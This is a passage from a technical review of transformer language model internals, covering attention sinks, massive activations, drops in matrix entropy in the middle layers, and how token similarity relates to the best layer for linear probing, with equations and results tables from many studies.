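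The 2025 paper measures the same effect using the distance between the vectors of the last two tokens in the longer text. With a causal mask, the second-to-last token has the same vector as if the text ended there, so this distance also compares the final vectors of the text with and without its last token. If token deviation is below $\Delta/2$, both tokens lie within $\Delta/2$ of the average, so they are less than $\Delta$ apart. Rank collapse therefore implies representational collapse. The reverse isn't true, because the last two tokens can coincide while the others remain distinct.

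### A bound on sensitivity

To measure mixing, Barbero and colleagues ask how much token $j$'s vector after $L$ layers changes if token $i$'s embedding changes slightly. They proved that

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} a^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots a^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}.$$

A path takes one step per layer, from token $i$ through positions $k_1, \dots, k_{L-1}$ to token $j$. Under a causal mask, each step stays in place or moves to a later position. The weight $a_{pq}$ is the attention from token $p$ to token $q$, summed over all heads, plus 1 for the residual connection if $p = q$. The constant $C$ bounds how much a layer can amplify a change.

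The bound helps explain over-squashing. In a text of five tokens and a network of three layers, 15 paths lead from the first token to the last position, but only one leads there from the last token, because that path has to stay at the last position in every layer. As the text gets longer, the last token still has one path, while more competing information arrives from the other tokens. This fits tests from 2024 in which Gemini 1.5 copied the first digit of a long row more reliably than the last.

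A sink reduces the weight of nearly all paths between ordinary tokens. The table shows the total weight of all paths from the second token to the fourth, in an example with four tokens and one head per layer. It compares even attention with a sink that receives 90% of every later token's attention, while the other 10% is spread evenly.

| Layers | Even attention | With a sink |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
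| 2 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 12 | 243 | 1.03 |

The reduction grows from about 8-fold in one layer to more than 200-fold in twelve, because the small weights multiply along each path. But these figures are for an upper bound on the real sensitivity. The bound also holds the attention weights fixed, although changing a token usually changes them too.

Barbero and colleagues infer from the bound that larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. This makes sense for depth, but the bound doesn't support it for length. With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, the weights of all paths into a position add up to $(H+1)^L$ however long the text is, so a longer text has more paths but its average input token has less influence. The argument for length has to rest on representational collapse instead.

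### Evidence from trained models

Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare and changed "greatest writer" to "best writer". When they removed the start marker, the change affected the representations of other tokens much more, and attention spread more evenly. This is direct evidence that the sink limits mixing in this model, but it comes from one pair of prompts, and removing the marker also makes the input unlike the model's training data.

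**Context length.** They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, using five billion tokens for each. Sinks were nearly absent at a length of 128 and became much more common at greater lengths before levelling off. The models had similar validation losses.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found no such trend in models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens each. They varied the positions at which the training loss counted:

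| Positions included in the loss | Sink rate |
|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% |

The last two models had the fewest sinks, although they should need them most if sinks were mainly a defence against mixing in long texts. The difference from the smaller models might come from size or amount of training, since doubling the training tokens raised the sink rate in Sun and colleagues' standard model from 46% to 63%.

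Barbero and colleagues compared model sizes in Meta's LLaMA 3.1 family by counting the heads that put more than 80% of their attention on the first token, averaged over 170 texts.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink | Other heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% | 17 |
| 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% | 17 |
| 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% | 28 |

The share of heads with a strong sink rises with model size, as they predicted. But the number of heads per layer without one, calculated from their figures, doesn't fall, so the larger models may just have more spare heads. The models also differ in width, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth.

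**Removing the first token.** In another experiment, Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models with and without a fixed start marker. Here they counted a head as a sink if it put at least 30% of its attention on the first token.

| Training | Test input | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker always first | Marker and text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Marker always first | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
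| No fixed marker | Text only | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Attention within documents, no start marker | Text only | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Attention within documents, marker before each | Marker and text | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Attention within documents, marker before each | Text only | 50.24% | 2.68 |

The rise from 2.69 to 7.56 shows that a model can come to depend completely on its marker. Removing the marker takes away the sink and also puts an ordinary word where the model has always seen the marker, so this result doesn't show which change caused the rise. Models that learned to form a sink at any first token did almost equally well with sink rates from 28% to 83%, so a high rate isn't necessary for a low loss, at least at this size.

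These experiments support the claim that sinks reduce mixing, but it is an inference that sinks arise to prevent collapse. One could test this more directly by training models whose heads cannot switch off and checking whether their tokens collapse.

### Rival explanations

A head may need a way to output nothing even when there is no danger of collapse. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, studied a task in which a model has to output the average of the preceding tokens at one marked position and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that solves this almost perfectly must direct nearly all the attention from unmarked positions to the first token. ReLU attention, whose weights needn't sum to one, can solve the task without a sink. Repeated mixing can't explain the sink here, because the model has only one layer.

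Experiments with gates also suggest that attention sinks let a head switch off. Qiu and colleagues gave heads another way to do this by multiplying each head's output by a learned gate between zero and one. Attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in their main comparison, the gated model also predicted text better. Sun and colleagues found that gates applied to each head suppressed sinks only when they responded to the current token's representation. Gates with fixed values left the sink rate above 40%.

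The gating results show that a good model doesn't need sinks, but it may still need to limit mixing. The gates in Qiu and colleagues' model were often nearly closed, so they might limit mixing in place of sinks. Newer models may therefore have far fewer sinks than LLaMA 3.1. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses gated attention, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026).

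Sun and colleagues propose that sinks also help heads focus on nearby words. A head can put its spare attention on the first token instead of on distant text that doesn't help the prediction. This would explain why sinks became rare when the loss excluded early positions, where the model has little context.

Sink rates also depend on design choices with no obvious link to collapse. Sun and colleagues raised the rate from 4% to 46% by widening each head from 8 to 128 dimensions, which gives each head more room to separate the sink's key from other keys. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* adds that no component of the 2026 study's circuit is essential to every model with sinks, so different models must build sinks in different ways.

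### Sinks compared with diagonal attention

A head can also avoid mixing if each token attends only to itself, so that all the weight in the attention matrix is on the diagonal. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, asked why sinks are more common than this pattern.

They first checked whether denser attention really makes tokens more alike when a residual connection is present. Their model moves gradually from diagonal attention to even attention over all permitted tokens. Let $W$ be the head's combined value and output matrix, $\beta$ the strength of the residual connection, and $B$ the covariance of a token with itself minus its covariance with other tokens. If tokens have positive inner products on average, then denser attention

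- raises their approximate cosine similarity if $\beta\,\mathrm{tr}(BW) > 0$;
- lowers it if $\beta\,\mathrm{tr}(BW) + \mathrm{tr}(BW^\top W) < 0$.

If $W$ multiplies every vector by the same number $\omega$, the second condition becomes $-\beta < \omega < 0$. For $\beta = 1$, this is the range of eigenvalues in which Dovonon and colleagues proved that differences between tokens dominate.

In four trained language models, about half the heads met the first condition and few met the second. Replacing the learned attention weights with uniform ones raised similarity substantially, which supports the view that sparse attention limits smoothing in practice. But Súkeník and colleagues enlarged each head's output to match the residual stream, so the measurements are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

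Diagonal attention also prevents mixing, but the head still adds a transformed copy of the token's own vector. Only a sink reliably reduces the output to zero. A token could attend to itself and have a value of zero, but then later tokens couldn't copy anything from it through that head. Assuming the first token's value is zero, Súkeník and colleagues proved that a sink is the only solution under conditions they found to hold in trained models.

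Sinks and diagonal attention can both prevent mixing, so over-mixing alone can't explain why sinks are so common. Súkeník and colleagues argue that sinks are favoured because they need smaller weights. For $n$ tokens at right angles to each other, the query–key matrix for a sink has a nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) proportional to $\sqrt n$, compared with $n$ for diagonal attention. With 100 tokens, the norm for the diagonal pattern is ten times as large. Weight decay, a standard part of training, penalises this norm and so favours the sink.

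They proved similar results for two artificial tasks, but only for a single layer with one head. Diagonal attention does occur in trained models. It made up at least 40% of the attention in 9.5% of heads in Gemma 7B, 6% in GPT-2 Medium and 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Where concept information stays

Sinks are weak in the first layers of many models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first two layers of Llama-2-7B attend mainly to recent tokens, while deeper layers concentrate on the first token. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) links this change to a sudden jump in the length of the first token's vector. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used a mixing score to measure how widely attention is spread in several models, and it fell from 0.70–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers.

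This suggests that early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and phrases, and that much of the resulting information then stays at those tokens' positions. If a prompt names a poison in its second sentence, the residual stream can preserve that concept at the word's position through many later layers. Unlike a probe at the word itself, a probe on the last token will find the concept only if an active head has copied it there.

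But a low mixing score doesn't rule out important transfers. A head that copies one relevant token to the last position has sharply focused attention, just like a head with a sink. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that the score doesn't distinguish between these patterns. Csordás and colleagues' experiments also suggest that information needed for an answer often reaches the last token around mid-depth, and Barbero and colleagues found that the middle layers of LLaMA 3.1 are especially active.

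None of these measurements tracks a particular concept, so a concept's location can only be inferred from the attention patterns. Probing every token position at every layer would show where the concept can be read. Replacing the vectors at selected positions would then show which copies of the concept the model uses.

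## Why middle layers measure as low-rank

In many trained language models, the matrix entropy of a prompt's tokens falls almost to zero in the middle layers and rises again near the end. In those middle layers, a single direction accounts for nearly all of the squared length of $X$, as it would after rank collapse. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute the drop to the extreme length of the first token's vector, a much simpler cause than rank collapse. The first token is usually also the attention sink.

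### Where the long vector comes from

Massive activations are extremely large values that appear in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens. Sun and colleagues tracked them through several Llama and Qwen models. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the seventh layer's MLP writes these values, and the residual connection carries them through the middle of the network. The MLPs of the last two layers then cancel them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. The layers in between also add to these coordinates, but their contributions are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

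An MLP in these models multiplies two linear functions of its input. In the layers that create massive activations, its output in an affected coordinate is roughly

$$\lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the normalised token vector, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is an exceptionally large number. Only tokens that align closely with $s$ produce a huge output.

The first token nearly always aligns with $s$. It can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns it towards $s$. In seven models, Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item in the first position, and at least 98% of them produced massive activations there. Full stops and line breaks can produce them too, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

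After normalisation, the few tokens with massive activations are almost identical to each other, even if they differed before. This similarity is caused by an MLP rather than by repeated averaging.

### A bound from one token

Let $x_0$ be the first token's vector and $\sigma_1$ the largest singular value of $X$. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

- $M = \lVert x_0 \rVert^2$ is the squared length of the first token.
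- $R = \sum_{i \ne 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2$ is the total squared length of all the others.
- $\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \ne 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the angle between token $i$ and the first token. It is the share of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction, so it runs from 0 to 1.

The largest value of $\lVert Xv \rVert^2$ over all unit vectors $v$ is $\sigma_1^2$. Choosing $v$ in the direction of the first token gives $\lVert Xv \rVert^2 = M + \alpha R$, so $\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R$.

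All the squared singular values add up to $M + R$. With $c = M/R$, the strongest direction therefore has a share of at least $p = (c+\alpha)/(c+1)$, which limits the entropy:

$$H(X) \le p\log\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log\frac{r-1}{1-p}.$$

Here $r$ is the rank of $X$. The right-hand side is the entropy when the strongest direction has share $p$ and the other $r-1$ directions split the rest equally.

According to this bound, entropy can fall either because the first token's vector is very long or because the other tokens' vectors align with it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that $\alpha R$ stayed small compared with $M$ in the compressed layers, so the first token's length accounts for nearly all of the drop.

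### Low entropy without similar tokens

Suppose a text has 100 content tokens of length 1 and a first token of length 100, all at right angles to each other. Then $M = 10{,}000$, $R = 100$, $\alpha = 0$ and $p = 100/101$. The bound equals the true entropy in this case, and both are about 0.10 nats out of a possible 4.6, even though no content token resembles another.

Compare this with a text that really is oversmoothed, in which 101 tokens of length 1 all have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with each other:

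| Measure | 100 content tokens alone | With the long first token | 101 similar tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine similarity | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Token deviation divided by norm | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| Effective rank | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Matrix entropy (nats) | 4.61 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Matrix entropy after scaling each token to length 1 | 4.61 | 4.62 | 0.10 |

The matrices in the last two columns have the same singular values apart from an overall scale. Any measure that depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values is therefore the same for both, even though one text has kept all its distinctions and the other has lost most of them. So low entropy of $X$ does not necessarily mean oversmoothing.

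The last row matters most for what the model computes next, because attention and MLPs receive normalised vectors. Their input is 101 distinct tokens in one case and 101 nearly identical ones in the other.

A first token with a large norm also distorts comparisons between inputs when their token vectors are averaged. For example, two texts may share this first token while their content tokens point in unrelated directions. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.99 to each average and the content contributes one of length 0.10, so the averages have a cosine similarity of 0.99. A linear probe is unaffected because its offset can cancel the shared vector.

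### Evidence from trained models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the first token's norm, the matrix entropy and the sink rate at every layer of six models (Pythia 410M and 6.9B, LLaMA 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B) on 7,500 school maths problems. When the first token's norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers, entropy dropped and most heads began to use that token as a sink.

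Changes in norm from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy (standard deviation 0.18 across models). Their correlation with changes in the sink rate one layer later was weaker, at 0.58. Code, web text and harder maths problems gave similar results. In Pythia, the pattern appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

Gemma 7B develops the same imbalance in a different way. All its tokens start with large norms, and then the first token's norm stays large while the others shrink. This fits the theorem, in which only the ratio of $M$ to $R$ matters.

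To test causation, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues set the output of LLaMA 3 8B's first MLP to zero at the first token only. That token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the others. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate fell from 0.85 or more to zero. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations over several layers, and the entropy drop disappeared only when the intervention covered all of them.

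The intervention gives clear support for the theorem because it changes only one row of $X$ at the output of the altered layer. Every content token has exactly the same vector there as in the original model, so any difference in entropy at that point comes from the changed row.

It is less clear how varied the content tokens are, because the units are ambiguous. The text gives entropy in bits, but the graphs are labelled "normalized entropy", which usually means entropy divided by its maximum. For a prompt of 150 tokens, the maximum is about 7.2 bits, so 0.5 bits would mean that one direction still dominates even without the massive activation. If 0.5 is instead a fraction of the maximum, it would mean that the tokens vary in many directions.

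The link to sinks also has exceptions. In some models, sinks persisted after the intervention had restored the entropy.

### Measurements without the first token

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this more directly by leaving out the first token and measuring again at the middle layer of several models. They pooled the tokens of up to 128 Wikipedia passages, subtracted the average token, and computed how much of the remaining variance lay along the strongest direction.

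| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B with its usual start marker, the dominant direction came almost entirely from the first token. The high values in the other rows probably come from massive activations at later tokens, such as full stops. The two Llama rows support this explanation, because removing the start marker is unlikely to make all the content tokens vary along one line.

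In a test on Qwen3 8B, Delisle and Tan excluded tokens by norm rather than by position. Leaving out the 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms, about one per 128-token passage, reduced the strongest direction's share at one layer from 99.7% to 2.9%. The same test on Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5 7B would show whether a few large-norm tokens explain the results for those models too.

The theorem also implies that the effect should weaken in longer texts, because each added token increases $R$ but not $M$. In Pythia 160M, the strongest direction's share of the variance was 88% for passages of 128 tokens, 67% for 512 and 33% for 2,049 (the longest passages joined several documents). Each time the length quadrupled, the ratio of this share to the remaining variance fell, first by a factor of 3.5 and then by 4.0, which is close to what a fixed number of large-norm tokens per passage would produce. Oversmoothing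 would more likely increase with length, since attention has more tokens to average.

Training creates the dominant direction. In untrained versions of Pythia 160M, the strongest direction's share was 4% to 5% at every layer. In the trained model, it reached 93% by the fourth of 12 layers. It was still 64% after the last layer, but the final normalisation reduced it to 6% by removing the differences in length.

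These measurements can't rule out oversmoothing altogether. Subtracting the average token also removes any vector that all tokens share, and most collapse theorems predict that such a vector grows. The low shares show that content tokens don't vary along a single line, but they could still have high cosine similarity. Computing cosine similarity and matrix entropy at every layer, excluding the long tokens, would test this.

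Leaving out tokens with unusually long vectors doesn't always remove the pattern across depth. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) originally included the markers at the start or end of each protein sequence, whose vectors were much longer than the rest. A corrected version left them out. The effective dimension was then higher, but it still rose and then fell with depth.

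Middle layers can have low matrix entropy within a prompt and still represent differences between prompts in many dimensions. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) reports that the intrinsic dimension of input representations, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, peaks in the middle layers. The peak was much smaller for random text and absent from untrained models.

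### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build a broader theory on these results, which they call Mix-Compress-Refine. It divides the network into three phases according to the first token's norm:

| Phase | Depth | First token's norm | Claim about information flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0–20% | Similar to the others | Broad attention combines tokens and gives each one its context |
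| Compression | 20–85% | Far larger | Sinks nearly stop exchange between tokens, and the model processes what each token already holds |
| Refinement | 85–100% | Similar again | Focused attention adds the details that next-token prediction needs |

The boundaries between phases are approximate. In some models the mixing phase lasts only one layer. The last phase begins gradually, because content tokens start to grow at 40% to 60% of depth and only later catch up with the first token. In this phase, many heads attend mainly to the current or previous token. Bloom 1.7B instead returns to broad mixing, perhaps because it is the only one of the six models without rotary position embeddings, which make such patterns easier to learn.

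The word "compression" is misleading if it refers to the content of the text. The dominant direction belongs to the first token, which can't hold a summary of the context because the causal mask prevents it from receiving information from later tokens. This conflicts with Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' suggestion that a few dominant directions preserve high-level context while the model discards redundant information. The model may well compress the content in these layers, but the evidence would have to come from the other tokens, which barely affect the entropy of $X$.

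The claim that mixing nearly stops is better supported, because it is based on attention patterns as well as entropy. But it seems too strong for some models, such as LLaMA 3.1, whose middle layers Barbero and colleagues found especially active.

Part of the disagreement may come from how sinks are defined. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues mostly used a threshold of 30%, while Barbero and colleagues used 80%. A head that gives the first token half of its attention is a sink only at the lower threshold, and it can still move a lot of information with the other half.

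Activity in the middle layers also depends on the prompt. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues took 20,000 web texts and compared those with the strongest sinks to those with the weakest. The early layers mixed about equally in both groups, but sink strength differed considerably in the middle and late layers. This result and the late mixing that Csordás and colleagues found in Qwen3-32B suggest that middle layers mix selectively.

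*The Devil is in the Spectrum* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats attention sinks as a form of collapse, but it measures the rank of the matrix that mixes the tokens, not the rank of $X$. Suppose that 100 tokens put all their attention on the first one, and a residual connection adds each token's old vector. The mixing matrix is then $I + A$, and its effective rank by the paper's measure (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value) is only 1.9. But if the first token's value vector is zero, the layer leaves every token unchanged. A low-rank mixing matrix therefore doesn't show that the tokens have lost information.

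### Models without the drop

Sun and colleagues provide indirect evidence that models can avoid the entropy drop without predicting text less well, which suggests that the drop serves no essential purpose. In their 7-billion-parameter models, they also varied the parts that create or sustain massive activations. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
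|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalise the outputs of attention and MLPs too | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replace normalisation with a bounded function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Add a learned gate to each channel of attention's output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

All three changes greatly reduced massive activations without making predictions worse. The first two left sinks in place, so sinks don't require massive activations, even though the two usually occur together. Sun and colleagues did not measure entropy in these models, but without an extremely long token, the theorem no longer guarantees that it is low.

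Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Width Transformers*, did measure entropy in a model that avoids the drop. The model's layers are wide at both ends and narrow in between, with the narrowest at 75% of depth. The residual stream keeps its full width, but a narrow layer reads and writes only some of the stream's coordinates. The rest stay unchanged until a wider layer uses them again.

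At 2 billion parameters, the standard transformer's normalised entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers. The entropy of a variable-width model with the same number of parameters and the same training data fell in the early layers but did not collapse, and it stayed higher than the standard transformer's from the middle layers to the end.

It also predicted text slightly better, with a loss of 2.726 compared with 2.751 for the standard model. Its average accuracy on 11 question-answering and language tasks was 57.2%, compared with 56.1%. It could match the standard model's loss with 22% less computation, according to curves fitted to several model sizes. A model doesn't need the entropy drop to predict well, at least at this scale.

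The comparison doesn't show that avoiding the drop caused the improvement. The new design also has a wider residual stream and lets early information bypass the middle layers, and either change might help by itself. When Wu and colleagues filled the returning coordinates with zeros instead of their earlier values, a smaller model lost more than half its advantage over the standard design.

They interpret the higher entropy as a more even use of the available dimensions, but they did not measure the first token's norm. So the content tokens might be more varied than in the standard model, or the first token might have a smaller norm.

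## Whether token similarity predicts the best layer for probing

A single vector with a very large norm can push matrix entropy almost to zero, so low entropy is weak evidence about the vectors a probe reads. Mean cosine similarity avoids this problem because it ignores norms, and because any one token, such as the first, is in only 0.1% of the pairs in a 2,000-token text. If mixing erases concepts, probes should do worse at layers where the token vectors are more similar.

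In *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) measured token similarity and probe accuracy in the same models. They compared two transformers, GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B, with state-space models from the Mamba family, which have no attention and instead pass a running summary of the text from token to token. All the models were trained on the same dataset.

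Some inputs contained a question and several documents, only one of which held the answer. Others contained a list of random key-value pairs and a request for the value of one key. A linear probe had to identify the right document or pair from the last token's vector. The table gives averages over both tasks for texts of about 2,000 tokens. Each peak accuracy is the last-layer accuracy plus the decline that Hoang and colleagues list.

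| Model | Token similarity in most layers | Similarity at the last layer | Best layer for the probe | Peak accuracy | Last-layer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 90% | 30% | about 10 of 32 | 78.4% | 53.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 70% | 30% | about 10 of 32 | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| Mamba2-2.7B | 30% | still low | 4 to 14 of 64 | 58.8% | 38.2% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 10% | 70% | 28 or later of 64 | 55.7% | 41.7% |

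In the two transformers, token similarity rises early and then stays roughly level until near the end, while probe accuracy peaks about a third of the way through the layers and then falls. Because similarity is nearly flat around the peak, it can't be used to locate it. The tokens become distinct again in the last layers, which should help the probe if similarity was the problem, but its accuracy ends 15 to 25 points below the peak.

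Tokens stay distinct throughout Mamba2-2.7B, yet its probe still loses 20 points. Only Mamba-2.8B roughly fits the oversmoothing account, with token similarity rising from about layer 40 as the probe gets worse. So token similarity alone doesn't predict the best layer for probing in these models.

Token similarity might even accompany the mixing that this probe needs. Information about which document is right comes from one part of the text, like the negation in the three-concept example, and reaches the last token only through mixing. The transformers had both the most similar tokens and the most accurate probes, but with two models of each kind, that could easily be a coincidence.

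Part of the contrast between the architectures may come from which vectors were measured. In Mamba-2.8B, a token's vectors at neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity near zero at some depths, and sometimes below it. For the residual stream to show this, a layer's output would have to cancel the incoming vector along that vector's own direction. Such values would be unremarkable if the vectors were the separate outputs of each block. If Hoang and colleagues measured those outputs, the Mamba figures aren't comparable with the transformer figures. The mismatch within the two transformers doesn't depend on this comparison.

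### Shared vectors and untrained networks

A long shared vector can raise cosine similarity without erasing any differences between tokens. To see how long it has to be, suppose each token is $x_i = m + r_i$, where $m$ is the same for all tokens and the individual parts $r_i$ have length $s$ and lie at right angles to $m$ and to each other. Every pair of tokens then has the similarity

$$\frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + s^2}.$$

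A similarity of 0.9 requires a shared vector $m$ only three times as long as the individual parts, and 0.7 requires one about 1.5 times as long. If $m$ is also the same in every text, it doesn't affect a linear probe.

Hoang and colleagues compared the vectors without subtracting a mean. GPT-Neo's 90% could therefore come from tokens losing their differences or gaining a large common part. Measuring again after subtracting the average vector over many texts would help distinguish these two explanations.

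In another useful control, Hoang and colleagues repeated the measurement on networks with random weights. GPT-Neo's tokens were 75% to 100% similar before any training. Mamba2-2.7B's tokens were at most 25% similar and became more alike only with training. They conclude that oversmoothing is built into the transformer architecture but arises through training in state-space models.

The first half of this agrees with the theory for random weights, in which the shared part of the tokens outgrows their differences. But it also makes similarity less useful for choosing a layer, because a random network has learned no concepts, yet its tokens are about as similar as those of a trained one. The similarity could also have different causes in the two networks, with averaging producing it in the untrained one and a learned constant vector producing at least part of it in the trained one.

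Probing the untrained networks would complete the control, because random layers can pass on a lot of information about their input. Some of the accuracy at layer 10 might therefore not depend on training.

### Middle layers on embedding benchmarks

The same early or middle peak appears on much broader tasks. Skean and colleagues used each layer's output as a text embedding, a single vector that represents a whole text, and scored it on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), including classification, clustering and reranking. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

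Picking the best layer after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain, because the best score can never be lower than the last layer's. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. Besides the best layer, they tested a fixed depth of 60%, although they chose it from the average best depth in the same experiments. The residual stream at 60% of depth beat the last layer in eight of the nine models, but only by 0.1 to 1.3 points, and was 1.1 points worse in the smallest Llama model.

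The normalised stream that enters the MLP at the same depth, $N(Y)$ in the notation used earlier, beat the last layer's residual stream in all nine models, by 2.0 to 3.5 points, so the choice of vector within a layer can matter more than the choice of layer. Normalisation adds no information, so its benefit over the unnormalised stream probably comes from scale. In an average over tokens, a few long vectors can outweigh all the others unless normalisation first makes the vectors similar in length.

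Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32-task experiment on larger models and trained probes on multiple-choice questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of model depth, and the peak layers did 10% to 20% better than early and late ones.

Next-token prediction followed a different pattern. Logit-lens perplexity on Wikipedia text fell steadily, from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. On the multiple-choice questions, logit-lens performance improved little until 40% to 60% of depth and then rose sharply, by which point probe performance on the same questions had already peaked and was declining.

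The lens exaggerates this contrast because it misses information that a probe can find. But the probes' decline is real, and the lens can't explain it.

### Does compression explain the peak?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute the middle peak to the drop in entropy. This is reasonable, because a text's vectors contain many details, such as exact wording, that don't matter for most classifications, and a probe trained on limited data can use them to fit noise. If the middle layers keep a few strong directions that carry the general meaning, a linear probe has fewer irrelevant details to fit. The last layers restore the details because predicting the next word requires them, and the probe becomes less accurate.

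Some evidence fits well with the idea that token similarity predicts the best layer for probing. Skean and colleagues tested five image models. Only AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next word, had both an entropy dip and a performance peak in its middle layers. Performance in the other four kept improving up to the last layer.

Skean and colleagues also found a strong association between entropy and task scores across the layers of Pythia 410M. This is weaker evidence, because any two quantities that change smoothly over 24 layers tend to be associated. Their main measure, distance correlation, also has no sign, so it can't show whether low or high entropy goes with better scores.

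The main difficulty with using token similarity to predict the best layer is that the drop in entropy comes mostly from the first token's vector. A probe on the last token doesn't use that vector, and a probe on the average of the tokens can cancel most of the vector's effect with its offset. The abstraction-phase study also found that differences between inputs span the most dimensions in the middle layers.

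BERT and Mamba both gave their best embeddings before the last layer, even though BERT's entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's changes much less than Pythia's. The best layer can therefore come before the last one without a deep dip in entropy.

The massive activation could still help indirectly, through the attention sinks that usually accompany it. One could test this by removing the massive activation and probing every layer again. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed it, but they report only entropy, norms and sink rates for that experiment. Nobody seems to have probed the layers after the removal. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes another intervention on massive activations, which weakens the sinks without eliminating them, so the experiment looks feasible.

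Odonnat and colleagues come closest. They left start markers and other special tokens out of the average before training the probe, and the small advantage at 60% of depth remained. The middle layer can therefore do better even when the massive first token is left out of the probe's input. But that token was still present while the model ran and could influence all the other tokens. Qwen3 also adds no start marker by default, so its first token was probably an ordinary word that stayed in the average.

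Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, present the most direct evidence against the compression account. They tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce embeddings. In one test, each sentence came with a paraphrase and a distractor that used most of the same words as the sentence but meant something else. A layer passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor.

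Performance dipped or stagnated at 40% to 60% of depth, where entropy was at or just past its lowest point, and recovered in later layers. Scores on most MTEB tasks were also weak in this region and usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one.

The massive activation may have caused some of that dip. Rizwan and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens and compared the directions of the averages, so a very long first-token vector would make every sentence look alike. Consistent with this, the dip was clearer for averaged vectors than for last-token vectors, whose results mostly stopped improving.

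But this can't be the whole explanation. A separate probe that had to identify each token from its own vector also did worst around the middle layers, and one model with full attention showed a similar dip even though its entropy stayed nearly constant with depth. Whatever the explanation, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the most compressed layer gives the best embedding.

### A genomic model just before compression

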